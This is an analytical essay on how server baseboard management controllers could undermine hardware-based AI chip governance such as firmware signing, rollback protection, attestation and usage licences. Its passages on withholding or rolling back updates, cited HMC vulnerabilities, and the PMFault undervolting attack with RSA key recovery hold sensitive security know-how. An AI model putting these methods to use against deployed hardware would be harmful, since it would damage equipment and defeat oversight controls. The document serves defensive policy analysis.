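# Baseboard management controllers and the security of AI chip governance

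## What a baseboard management controller is, and what governance asks of AI chips

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that manages the rest of the server. It has its own processor, its own firmware (the software stored permanently in a device) and its own network port. An administrator in another building can use it to switch the server on or off, install new firmware, read temperatures and take over the screen and keyboard. None of this depends on the host, meaning the server's main processors and the operating system or hypervisor running on them.

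Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, sit in servers of this kind, often eight to a machine. The United States restricts exports of the most capable GPUs, and researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip, so that it would, for example, reject altered firmware or stop working when a licence expired. But a chip gets its power and firmware through its server, and the server's BMC carries out commands from whoever controls it, whether that is an intruder or the company that the rules constrain.

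### The hardware

Lambert (2016), in a master's report at the University of Texas, described the typical BMC as a system-on-chip (a processor and its peripherals on one piece of silicon) that has its own memory, permanent storage and sensors and runs an embedded version of Linux. That description still fits, though the chips have become more powerful. Aspeed, a Taiwanese chip designer, dominates the market, according to DIGITIMES. The server maker Supermicro's current boards use Aspeed's AST2600, which has two Arm processor cores, with 4 GB of memory and a gigabit network connection. Its boards from four generations earlier used an older Aspeed chip with 1 GB of memory.

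A BMC starts before the rest of the server and keeps running after the server shuts down. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), published guidance on these controllers jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA). Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes its central point, which is that the firmware runs as soon as the server receives power and has access to all the server's resources. SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* notes that the BMC still works when the machine is shut down, if it is plugged in. The GPUs do not stay on with it, so the BMC can be reachable while the chips it manages are off. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article warns that Dell's controller does not list an NVIDIA GPU board in its inventory while the system is off.

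On Supermicro's boards, the BMC can have a dedicated network port or share one with the host, in which case management traffic travels over the same cable as ordinary traffic. NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, the DGX H100/H200, has a dedicated BMC port, and NVIDIA's *Security* page for it recommends a separate management network behind a firewall.

Some servers have a removable BMC. ServeTheHome reports that in servers built to NVIDIA's modular MGX design, the BMC sits on a small card that an engineer can swap for another maker's. This is convenient for server makers, but it also means that anyone who can open the server may be able to replace the whole controller.

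### Whose firmware, and who runs it

AMI (American Megatrends) sells a family of controller software called MegaRAC to server makers, who ship it under their own brands. OpenBMC is the open-source alternative, which NVIDIA describes as a framework for building a complete Linux image for the controller. Dell has iDRAC, HPE has iLO, and Supermicro offers its own firmware. The same hardware can sometimes run more than one of these. For example, the Axiado module that ServeTheHome saw runs either OpenBMC or MegaRAC.

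Several organizations therefore handle a single BMC. Aspeed designs the chip, AMI or an in-house team writes most of the code, a server maker integrates and sells it, and the buyer administers it. The buyer's role matters most for governance. Under the instructions in NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, part of the DGX H100/H200 manual, the customer connects the port, logs in, changes the credentials and adds or removes users. NVIDIA makes the GPUs that would have to fulfil the promises, but it has no standing role in running the BMC once it has sold the server, and neither does a regulator.

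The buyer can send the BMC commands but does not fully control its software. An administrator can reset the server or install a firmware file, but the BMC runs its vendor's code unless somebody replaces it, which vendors try to prevent. NVIDIA's DGX systems block unsigned firmware. Supermicro lists signed BMC images among its features, along with a hardware root of trust, the component from which checks on other firmware start. Whether an owner can make the BMC send false reports depends largely on how well such checks work.

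### Connections in an eight-GPU server

The host's main processors begin by running firmware (the BIOS, or its successor UEFI) from a flash chip on the main board. Administrators routinely upgrade this firmware through the BMC, as Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) explains, so the BMC needs some access to the flash. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's offensive security team examined a widely used firmware package from AMI and found that the BMC could read and write the host's flash. The team used this access to switch off Secure Boot, the check that allows only signed software to start the machine. Other products may allow less, but NSA (2023) lists disabling Secure Boot as a general danger of a hijacked BMC. It also names as a target the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that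 stores keys and records how the host booted. Any assurance about a GPU that depends on the host being trustworthy is therefore also vulnerable, because the BMC can tamper with the firmware that starts the host.

The BMC also monitors the machine's hardware and controls its power. On the DGX H100/H200, its dashboard shows voltages, processor and memory temperatures, power supply status and fan speeds, and its menu has buttons for power on, power off, power cycle and hard reset. For each GPU, the BMC displays an identifier, the firmware version and the number of memory pages the GPU has taken out of use.

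The GPUs share a separate board with the switches and links that join them. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft specification for the Open Compute Project (an industry body for shared data-centre designs), Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google expect any such board to have its own management controller. On NVIDIA's boards this is the HGX management controller (HMC), which sits between the server's BMC and the GPUs. There is little public documentation of the HMC. NVIDIA's DGX release notes mention it in passing, in a fix for a fault that occasionally hid it from the BMC after a restart. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the specification for managing the eight-GPU board from outside the host, but gives only its title and its document number in NVOnline, the company's partner portal. Outsiders have to work out much of the HMC's behaviour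 from the general standards and from firmware that researchers have taken apart.

In the specification, the server's BMC connects to this second controller through two kinds of link. A network connection carries most commands and all firmware updates. A slow, simple serial bus (I2C or I3C) carries readings that the BMC needs often, such as the temperatures used to control cooling.

Voltage regulators convert the server's supply to the low voltage a chip runs on. For GPUs on separate plug-in cards, Blocker and colleagues require the card's controller to report on its regulators wherever the hardware has suitable sensors. The card must also offer a power cap, a reset and a reset to default settings. The standard does not require a control that sets a voltage, but it sets only minimum requirements. Whether a BMC can do more to a regulator depends on how the board is wired and what the regulator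 accepts.

An administrator who looks at the GPUs through the BMC sees the BMC's copy of their data. In *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, slides by engineers at Dell and Microsoft, Raineri and Ramachandran (2025) explain that the system BMC merges the GPU board's data into its own records, changing addresses and links to avoid collisions. They are concerned about compatibility, since two vendors can merge the same board's data in different ways. Merging also matters to a verifier (the regulator, chip maker or customer that relies on a chip's reports), because nothing in the merged copy proves where the data came from unless the GPU signed the underlying data.

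The host can also act on the BMC. The DGX manual shows how to set the BMC's network address from the host's command line, and NVIDIA later added a setting that can limit which management commands the host may send or hide the interface from it. Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* notice describes a 2019 flaw in the design of two older Aspeed chips that let the host read and write the BMC's memory at will, so anyone who controlled the host could also take control of the BMC.

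### What the messages carry

Engineers call management through the BMC "out-of-band" and management through the host "in-band". Lenovo's *Management options* page for a current GPU rack includes both. Administrators reach the host BMC through a web page or through Redfish, while NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, monitors the GPUs in-band. Redfish is one of five standards that recur in accounts of BMCs. IPMI is the oldest, and the industry body DMTF maintains the other four.

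| Standard | Who uses it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| IPMI | Administrators or the host, to command the BMC | Power commands, choice of boot device, user accounts, sensor readings |
| Redfish | Administrators, to command the BMC; the BMC, to command the GPU board's controller | The same kinds of command as web requests, plus inventories, settings and firmware files |
| MCTP | Controllers and devices inside the server | Other protocols' messages: it supplies the envelope and the address |
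| PLDM | The same devices, usually inside MCTP | Sensor readings, controls such as a power cap, firmware updates |
| SPDM | The same devices, usually inside MCTP | Certificates, challenges and signed measurements of firmware |

In the specification by Blocker and colleagues, the operator's BMC sits at the top of the MCTP bus and allocates every address below it, either directly or by giving a block of addresses to an intermediate controller. The BMC also sets up the routes that messages take to reach a GPU.

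SPDM is the item on the list closest to what governance needs, because it lets a device prove its identity and report a measurement (a cryptographic fingerprint) of its firmware. The draft requires accelerators to take fresh measurements each time and sign them, but it has the BMC request and check those measurements. This suits a cloud company that wants to know whether its own GPUs are genuine, but a regulator abroad cannot rely on the BMC's report of the result. The regulator needs the GPU's signed statement itself and must check it on a computer that the owner does not control.

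### The guarantees

Proposals to govern AI through its hardware require more than a signed list of firmware versions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe functions that a chip or nearby components could perform, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. Some of the 20, such as inspections and billing records, need nothing from the chip. Others depend on chip-level guarantees, which the chip's own hardware and firmware would have to uphold. Ansari's list includes four of these guarantees, namely attestation, location verification, usage limits and compute metering. Authenticated firmware is a fifth, though Ansari does not list it separately because the paper treats it as an existing chip feature on which other mechanisms build.

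With authenticated firmware, the chip runs only code signed by its maker. A root of trust inside the chip checks the signature at start-up, before the code runs.

Attestation is a statement of a chip's identity, firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a key that never leaves it. A remote verifier checks the signature against a public key it already trusts.

Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is. In the leading proposal, servers at known locations send challenges to the chip, which signs its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before a reply arrives puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from that server.

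A usage limit or licence lets a chip do a set amount of work, then stops or slows it until its operator obtains a new signed authorisation. One scheme Ansari discusses would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance.

In compute metering, a chip keeps and signs a count of the work it has done, measured in arithmetic operations, clock cycles or a similar unit. A verifier could compare the count with what a developer declared about a training run.

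These are at very different stages. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 already has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, start-up checks on signed firmware and the ability to attest. Ansari rates location checks by signal delay as near-term, but says metering and hardware-enforced licences still require research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) had already listed location verification, tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement of usage restrictions as unsolved. The H100 has counters for operations, data transfers and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering because they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

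Authenticated firmware is the most important of the five. In most designs, the code that signs the attestation, answers the location challenge and counts the operations is firmware or depends on it. If an attacker can change that code, the other four provide little assurance. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms may need no new silicon and could reach existing chips as firmware or driver updates, which they value because growing numbers of chips are leaving factories without any such functions. This is one of the more practical ideas in the literature, but it would increase the dependence on firmware, since every mechanism delivered that way relies on the server's update system. In an eight-GPU server, that system runs through the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* page.

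### Two adversaries

An outside intruder starts with no access. To use the BMC against the GPUs, the intruder has to reach the management network and then find a flaw, steal a password or come in through the host. The server's owner shares the verifier's interest in keeping the intruder out. NSA and CISA wrote their advice for this case. They recommend stronger credentials, prompt updates, monitoring of the BMC's integrity and a separate network for its traffic.

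An owner who is the adversary already has most of the access an intruder wants, because the owner set the administrator password, runs the management network and can open the case. The owner is also the party that an export control or a treaty would constrain. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users, whereas in AI chip governance "the users themselves could be attackers", and they conclude that resistance to physical tampering becomes essential. The agencies' advice doesn't protect against such an owner, who would be the one carrying it out. A firewall around the BMC may even help the owner by blocking inspectors' tools.

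An intruder who takes full control of a BMC can run new code on it, which the owner's password alone does not allow. The owner can try to gain the same control by exploiting the same flaws on a machine that nobody is defending, trying again after each failure, or can replace the controller. A guarantee that holds against a determined owner will therefore generally hold against an intruder too, but testing it only against intruders gives rather little evidence about whether it would work for a treaty.

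Some owners will be more determined than others. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, which runs from attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who do not care who finds out. From the evidence so far, I would guess that the middle group has the most to gain from the BMC, because commands sent through a management port leave the chip's package intact, and the DGX manual lists erasing event logs among the BMC's ordinary functions. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than impossible. Interference through the BMC makes that standard harder to meet because it may leave no broken seal.

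### Four questions

A hostile BMC may be able to undermine a guarantee in one way even if it cannot in another. For example, a BMC that cannot fake a signature may still be able to withhold the signed message.

1. Can the BMC forge it? A statement signed with a key inside the GPU is hard to counterfeit from outside. A temperature or power reading that the BMC passes on unsigned is whatever the BMC reports.
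2. Can the BMC suppress it? A controller that carries the chip's messages can drop them, and one that controls the power can silence the chip altogether. The damage then depends on the verifier's rule for silence, and in particular on whether a missing report counts as a fault or as a violation.
3. Can the BMC roll it back? An older firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip needs a record of its own, out of the BMC's reach, of the oldest version it may accept. Licences have the same weakness, and O'Gara and colleagues would number them so that the chip rejects any with a lower number than the last one used.
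4. Can the BMC disturb the chip that keeps it? Signature checks and counters are circuits, and they work correctly only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and timing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that merely powering off a chip could open the way to tampering with a licensing mechanism, and power is the one thing that every BMC controls.

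## How the controller updates GPU firmware

In NVIDIA's multi-GPU servers, new GPU firmware is normally installed through the BMC, and on some recent machines this is the only way to install it. An administrator uploads a file to the BMC, which passes it to the GPU board, where chips check that the firmware is genuine before running it. Whoever controls the BMC therefore has a lot of influence over which of NVIDIA's firmware versions a GPU runs. Getting a GPU to run code that NVIDIA did not sign is much harder, because the BMC does not perform that check.

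### One update on a DGX H100

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes how to update firmware on the DGX H100/H200. The firmware comes in two packages, one for the motherboard tray (the host's main board and the BMC) and one for the GPU tray. Installing both takes about 90 minutes, and updating the network adapters takes another 30.

The administrator first has to stop all work on the GPUs. Even running nvidia-smi, the monitoring tool, can block an update of the VBIOS, which is the firmware that starts the GPU. The update then goes in this order:

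1. The administrator asks the BMC for the installed versions and compares them with those in the packages.
2. The BMC installs its own new firmware and restarts.
3. The BMC updates the rest of the motherboard tray, including the host's BIOS, the power supplies and the switches that connect the host to its devices.
4. The administrator sends the GPU package to the BMC over Redfish. The components of the GPU tray then update in parallel. They include the VBIOS, the NVSwitch chips that link the GPUs, a reprogrammable chip (FPGA) and the external roots of trust.
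5. The GPU tray copies the new firmware to backup storage in the background, and the administrator checks that the copy has finished.
6. The administrator switches the system off and on again, and the components start from the new firmware.
7. The administrator asks the BMC for the versions again, has it make backup copies of its own firmware and the BIOS, and then disconnects the power supplies for five or six minutes.

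The administrator then updates the network adapters from the host. The host's Trusted Platform Module (a security chip) and storage drives come last, and recent BMC versions can deliver the firmware for both.

The fourth step is a single command in NVIDIA's instructions, but the package passes through two controllers. The BMC sends it to the HMC, the management controller on the GPU board, which distributes the contents. The package follows the PLDM standard, under which a header lists the devices that each firmware image is for. The sending controller offers a device its image. If the device accepts, it requests the image piece by piece, checks it, writes it to storage and reports the result. The standard leaves the checking to the device, and the controller receives only the result. The controller then tells the device to activate the new version, which often takes effect only after a reset.

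The administrator checks the firmware version through the BMC both before and after the update, so a hostile BMC could report the new version while the old one is still running. Detecting this would require a version statement signed by the GPU itself.

### Differences between servers

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the newer DGX B300 follows nearly the same order. The update skips components that already have the packaged version. On every machine updated this way, the power cycle after the GPU update also restores the BMC's factory settings, including its default administrator password. For the short time until the administrator sets a new password, anyone who can reach the management network can log in.

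The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs spread across several server trays. According to Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, updating a tray's HMC also updates its processors and GPUs automatically. The administrator uploads a single package through the BMC. For this family of servers, which pair NVIDIA's GPUs with its own Grace processors, NVIDIA lists the firmware of the GPU, the BMC and the BMC's external root of trust as updatable out-of-band but not in-band. A customer who has taken control of the host therefore has no documented way to rewrite the GPU's firmware from there, which protects cloud companies from their tenants. But it also means that a trustworthy host cannot install a GPU patch if a malicious BMC blocks it.

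Firmware updates work differently for Intel's accelerators, at least in Supermicro's servers. *UpdateGpu*, a page from the manual for Supermicro's update tool, lists which components the tool can update through the BMC and which through the host. Through the BMC, the tool can update the retimers, which are chips that clean up signals on long connections, and the management controller that accompanies Intel's Max-series GPUs. The main firmware of the Max GPU and the flash memory of Intel's Gaudi accelerator appear only under the commands that run through the host. For the H100 board, by contrast, even the tool's in-band command uses the BMC's Redfish interface, which the host can reach from inside the server. An intruder who controlled only the BMC would thus have less direct access to an Intel accelerator's main firmware than to an H100's. The difference matters little to an owner, who controls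 both the BMC and the host.

These procedures interrupt the whole machine. *System and method for graphics processing unit firmware updates* (Bisa, Gavvala and colleagues, 2021), a Dell patent, describes a way to avoid this. The BMC signals one GPU to pause, and the GPU signals the host to stop sending it work. Once the work has stopped, the BMC sends the firmware and restarts only that GPU. In one version, the first GPU then passes the new firmware to neighbouring GPUs over the fast links between them. The patent does not show that Dell sells such a system. If Dell did, a BMC could change the firmware on one GPU while the host and the other GPUs kept running, and an outside observer would have less to notice than when the whole server goes down.

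The GPUs need power for an update. NVIDIA writes that BMCs in general can push firmware updates even when a system is off, but Dell explains that its update package for the H100 board stops in that case because the board is missing from the BMC's inventory. Dell's remedy is to switch the server on and try again. The BMC can also switch the server on, so the need for power inconveniences administrators but would barely hinder an attacker.

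### What NVIDIA signs, and where the chips check it

NVIDIA signs the firmware packages it gives to customers. If only the BMC checked that signature, a hostile BMC could skip the check. The GPU therefore has to check its own firmware every time it starts, because its flash memory may have changed since the last start.

To sign firmware, NVIDIA computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes) and processes the hash with a private key that only NVIDIA holds. The GPU recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it using the matching public key. If an attacker has altered the firmware, the new hash doesn't match the old signature and the check fails.

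NVIDIA added security features to its GPUs over four generations, according to the company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The V100 authenticated its start-up firmware. With the T4, NVIDIA began encrypting the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, added an external root of trust (eRoT), a separate microcontroller that checks whether the firmware is still valid. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added confidential computing mode.

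An external root of trust usually holds the main chip in reset, reads the flash memory, and releases the chip only if the contents pass its check. On an H100, the GPU's on-die root of trust then checks the firmware again. The GPU's Secure Boot, which is separate from the host's, allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. Nertney writes that once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset.

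An attacker who can rewrite the flash still cannot choose what the GPU runs. If the attacker uses the BMC to overwrite the VBIOS with their own program, and nothing on the board stops the write, the signature check fails at the next start and the GPU does not run the program. This disables the GPU but does not give the attacker control of it. Gaining control would take NVIDIA's private key, a bug in the code that checks the signature, or a physical disturbance that makes a correctly written check give the wrong answer.

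How reliable this protection is depends on its implementation. Nertney describes NVIDIA's own product, so the paper is good evidence of the design but weaker evidence that the design has no bugs. Supermicro also designed its BMCs to accept only signed images, but researchers got past the check. The code for a chip's first check is typically small, so bugs in it are rare, but it is also permanent, so the manufacturer may be unable to fix them without making a new chip.

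Firmware signed by NVIDIA can also contain flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a misconfigured VBIOS on NVIDIA's HGX and DGX systems that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) covers a VBIOS flaw on eight-GPU Hopper boards that let a tenant without administrator rights over the server put a GPU into a bad state. Both notices list denial of service as the consequence, so neither shows an attacker running their own code. Because of flaws like these, it matters whether a GPU will accept an old version of its signed firmware.

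### Flaws in the HMC

NVIDIA designed the HMC to partly isolate the GPUs from the server's BMC. Two NVIDIA security bulletins from 2025 concern flaws that removed this isolation.

The first, which NVIDIA published on 4 March 2025 and rated High, covers eight-GPU Hopper boards. NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that a person with administrative access to the BMC might gain administrative access to the HMC. Possible consequences include running code and tampering with data. NVIDIA classified the flaw under unsafe debugging access, a category for systems whose internal parts can be reached through tools meant for engineers. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) gave it a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and recorded no known exploitation the day after the bulletin.

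The second is NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 16 September, which covers the HMC and BMC of its newer systems. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), an entry in another public register of flaws, describes the problem in the same words as the first, this time for the GB200, GB300 and B300. The affected version was 1.2 for the GB200. The affected versions for the other two include 0.8 for the GB300, marked as a development release, and 0.6 for the B300, so NVIDIA seems to have caught the flaw early on both. The flaw may have a different cause from the Hopper one, but the same boundary failed in two successive generations of hardware.

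Vulners, a search service for security notices, lists NVIDIA's bulletins from November 2025 to early June 2026, and none of them has the HMC or the BMC in its title. The closest is NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 24 March, about a different microcontroller in B300 systems. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-33242 Detail*, an attacker could change settings on that microcontroller that NVIDIA does not support, which might stop the system or corrupt data. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.4 of the firmware.

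The HMC sits between the BMC and the GPUs, so an attacker who controls it could drop an update or misreport its result even if the BMC were not compromised. However, the published descriptions of the two HMC flaws do not mention unsigned code on a GPU, and the check inside the GPU does not rely on the HMC. The code execution they describe is most likely on the HMC itself.

The severity scores also reflect the risk from an intruder better than the risk from a regulated owner. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score when an attacker needs high privileges to exploit it. The Hopper flaw requires administrator access to the BMC, which the owner already has. A regulator who ranked flaws by their published scores would therefore rank these two too low.

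### Withholding or interrupting an update

Keeping a GPU on old firmware doesn't require breaking a signature. A hostile BMC can discard the update package and report success, or the owner can leave the update uninstalled. This matters for O'Gara and colleagues' suggestion that some governance functions could reach existing chips through firmware updates, because NVIDIA can write and sign such an update but the owner decides whether to install it.

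Owners also have ordinary reasons to delay updates. In a cluster of 1,000 eight-GPU servers, 90 minutes of downtime per server adds up to 12,000 GPU-hours, not counting downtime to update the network adapters. A rule that required updates would have to allow time for scheduling, and an owner who wanted to avoid a new restriction could wait until the deadline and then request an extension.

A licensing scheme could put pressure on an owner to update a chip's firmware. If the chip needs a new authorisation every few months, the issuer can refuse one until the chip proves that it runs the current firmware. This works only if the firmware already on the chip enforces licences. A chip that shipped without that function will keep working with its old firmware, so the first governance update would have to depend on something outside the chip, such as a contract, an inspection or a condition of sale.

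Owners may also be able to update some components without updating others. NVIDIA's update tool accepts a file that names the components to update, and the DGX instructions use one to update the BMC alone. On the GB300, Lenovo's procedure bundles the HMC's firmware with the GPUs' firmware, so an owner who followed it to fix the HMC would also install any new GPU firmware in the package. But I would not rely on bundling as a safeguard, because it is meant to make updates convenient and a later version of the tool could separate the components again.

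Interrupting an update does more damage. NVIDIA warns that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable, and the sample output in *UpdateGpu* includes an instruction not to cut the server's power, which a BMC can do. Backup storage limits the harm, because a component with two copies of its firmware can start from one if the other is incomplete. NVIDIA's tool refers to an active and an inactive slot, and it can keep checking until the two match.

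An intruder could sabotage a data centre remotely by interrupting a firmware update to disable expensive GPUs. An owner would rarely gain from destroying their own GPUs, unless a chip held an incriminating record, such as a count of more work than the owner declared. Because updates do sometimes fail, the owner could plausibly blame the loss on a failed update. A verifier who relied on such counts would want to see the dead board before accepting the loss.

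### Rollback

NVIDIA's signature on a firmware release stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the firmware, so an attacker can restore the flaw by reinstalling the old version unless the chip has a further check to prevent this.

Chip makers commonly prevent this in two ways. A version counter records the lowest firmware version the chip may run, and a revocation list records particular versions or signing keys that the chip must reject. Both need memory that nobody can reset, so designers often use fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that the chip can burn out but not restore.

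Suppose a GPU's firmware has had three releases, all correctly signed. Release 1 is sound, release 2 introduces a serious flaw and release 3 repairs it. The chip already runs release 3, and an attacker tries to install release 1 or release 2.

| Release | Signature check only | Counter set to 3 | Release 2 revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| 2 (flawed) | Runs | Refused | Refused |
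| 3 (repaired) | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The chip runs release *v* only if the release has a valid signature and *v* ≥ *m*, where *m* is the minimum stored in the counter. In the simplest design, *m* is the number of fuses burnt so far, so it can never fall, and a chip with 32 fuses for this purpose can raise it only 32 times. Manufacturers therefore often give firmware a separate security number, which they raise only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Customers can then switch between releases that share a number, for example when a new one turns out to be slow.

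The counter has to be inside the chip. If it were in flash memory that the BMC could rewrite, an attacker could restore the old number along with the old firmware. The chip also has to raise the minimum version at the right time. The backup slot holds the previous release until the background copy finishes, so a chip that raised the minimum before then would reject the backup when it might need it. If the chip raised the minimum too late, an attacker would have longer to load the flawed release.

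Neither method protects the chip if the BMC withholds an update. In most designs, the chip gets a new minimum version number from the new release or from a signed message that comes with it. If the BMC never delivers release 3, the chip will still accept release 2.

Manufacturers raise the counter to block releases with security flaws. But an owner could escape a usage limit by installing any release from before NVIDIA added the limit, even one with no security flaw. NVIDIA would therefore also have to raise the counter whenever it added a governance function, which would use up a fuse each time and prevent honest customers from going back to a release they trusted.

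GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists the board firmware affected by the Hopper HMC flaw as versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0, all of them NVIDIA's own releases. Two days after the bulletin, the UAE Cyber Security Council told operators in *Security Updates* (2025) that NVIDIA had released a fix. An owner who installed the fix and later wanted control of the HMC could try to reinstall version 1.5.0. Whether the board would accept it depends on its rollback protection.

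NVIDIA documents some of this protection. Nertney lists revocation among the external root of trust's firmware checks, so boards from the Ampere generation onwards have some way to refuse a signed version. But neither NVIDIA's update instructions for the DGX H100 and DGX B300 nor Lenovo's for the GB300 mention a minimum version, a counter or a refusal to install older firmware. The Supermicro tool's page gives no such rule for NVIDIA's or Intel's accelerators either.

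NVIDIA's instructions describe an upgrade rule and a force-update setting, but neither shows whether the system has rollback protection. On the DGX H100, administrators with the earliest firmware must either install an intermediate version before moving to release 24.09.1 or restore the factory settings afterwards. This rule applies to upgrades and does not prevent downgrades. The force-update setting appears to make NVIDIA's update tool reinstall components that it would normally skip because they already have the packaged version. Even if the setting also lets the tool install older versions, the roots of trust could still refuse to run them.

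A verifier should therefore not assume that a patched H100 will stay patched. NVIDIA could clarify whether a patch can be undone by publishing, for each firmware release, the oldest version a GPU will still run after installing it. Until then, a verifier with a spare server could install the latest release, try to go back to an earlier one and see whether the GPUs start.

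## How the controller switches, resets and limits power

Anyone who can log in to the BMC as an administrator can cut the server's power or restart it, and can usually reset its GPUs and lower their power limits. A command to switch off doesn't need NVIDIA's signature, unlike new firmware, which a GPU checks for that signature before running. On some boards, the BMC can also change the voltage that reaches a processor, which can destroy the chip or make it calculate wrongly. People who want to govern AI hardware are interested in these commands because the commands already work remotely on today's servers.

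### Four levers

The BMC controls the server's power through signals on the main board. It can request a shutdown from the host's operating system, which can ignore the request. It can also force the power off whether or not the operating system responds, like holding down the power button on a laptop. A forced power-off during training loses all work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

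To reset a GPU without restarting the server, the BMC on an eight-GPU machine sends a request over its network link to the HMC, a second controller located on the GPU board. A designer could program the HMC to reject the request, for example during a firmware update. The GPU cannot block a reset that arrives as an electrical signal, but if the reset arrives as a message, the GPU's firmware has to be working well enough to act on it.

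A power cap takes the same route, but the GPU enforces it. The administrator sets a maximum number of watts, and the GPU slows down until it draws less than that. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that NVIDIA's H200 does this mainly by lowering the clock speed of its cores, while its memory stays at normal speed. The GPU can reject a cap outside its permitted range. The host can also set caps, through nvidia-smi, so a cap meant to restrain the owner would have to override the host's setting.

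A processor normally requests a voltage from its regulator over a dedicated link. Many server regulators also accept commands over PMBus, a power-management standard that uses the slow I2C serial bus, and can carry them out without authorization from the processor. A four-byte command takes 36 clock cycles, or less than half a millisecond at 100 kHz, the bottom of the bus's speed range.

| Lever | Path from the BMC | What can refuse it | Speed |
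|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | Signals on the main board | The host can ignore an orderly shutdown but not a forced one | Seconds if forced |
| GPU reset | Network link to the HMC, then the GPU | The HMC, if its firmware has a rule for this | Probably seconds |
| GPU power cap | Network link to the HMC, then the GPU | The GPU, outside its permitted range | Probably seconds or less |
| Regulator voltage | PMBus, where the board connects it to the BMC | The regulator, or a filter on the bus | Milliseconds |

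The times for the reset and the cap are estimates from how the parts connect, not measurements.

### PMFault

Chen and Oswald (2023) showed in *PMFault* what can happen when a regulator accepts voltage commands from the BMC. They studied Supermicro's X11SSL-CF, a widely used server board, with an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor. On this board, the BMC, the processor and the regulator share a bus by default. In override mode, the regulator follows PMBus commands and ignores the processor's requests. Two jumpers on the board can disconnect the regulator from the bus, but Supermicro's manual did not mention them.

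The attacker in their study has administrator rights on the host but no physical access to the machine. This attacker could install altered firmware on the BMC or use an ordinary IPMI function that relays messages onto the bus, and neither method required the BMC's password. The researchers also tried sending the commands directly from the host's processor, but it stalled as soon as the regulator switched to the new setting and could not finish the attack. The BMC kept running because it has its own processor.

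In the first attack, they lowered the voltage while the Xeon computed signatures inside an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel's processors are meant to protect even from the host's administrator. They ran 253 tests in about nine hours. Faults occurred in 194, and in 66 the researchers could work out the secret signing key from the faulty result.

A common shortcut in RSA, the signature method they attacked, can let one faulty signature reveal the private key. An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *p* × *q*, where *p* and *q* are secret primes. To save time, the processor computes the signature once modulo *p* and once modulo *q*, then combines the two results. Suppose a fault corrupts only the result modulo *q*. If *m* is the message as prepared for signing and *e* is the public exponent, the faulty signature *s* satisfies *s*^*e* ≡ *m* modulo *p* but not modulo *q*. The difference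 *s*^*e* − *m* is therefore a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, so its greatest common divisor with *N* is *p*. Anyone who knows *p* can calculate the private key.

In the second attack, the researchers raised the voltage. Intel specifies a maximum of 1.52 V for this Xeon, but software could switch off the regulator's over-current protection and set voltages far above that. The researchers measured about 2.84 V for about a millisecond, and two such pulses destroyed the processor within a few seconds. They destroyed a second, identical Xeon the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

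Chen and Oswald believe the flaw affects all of Supermicro's 11th-generation boards. They lowered the voltage on two other boards, the X11SPG-TF and the X11SSE-F, until the systems crashed, but did not try to destroy them because the machines belonged to a third party. On an ASRock board, they could not set a precise voltage but could turn the regulator off. Restarting that server through the BMC then put it in an endless boot loop, and an administrator had to disconnect its power by hand.

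Supermicro's newer X12DPi-NT6 resisted the attack. Its BMC accepts only signed firmware and filters messages to the regulator, and its processor has no connection to the regulator's bus. Supermicro had made these changes before the researchers reported the problem. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable.

Chen and Oswald argue that signing the BMC's firmware is not enough, since another flaw could still give an attacker access to the bus. They recommend voltage regulators with a maximum output fixed in hardware. This would protect a chip from destruction but not from a voltage that is too low, so they also recommend monitoring or regulating the voltage inside the chip's package. They point out that SGX attestation covers neither the board's wiring nor the BMC's firmware. A remote verifier could therefore receive a valid report from a processor whose voltage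 an attacker controls.

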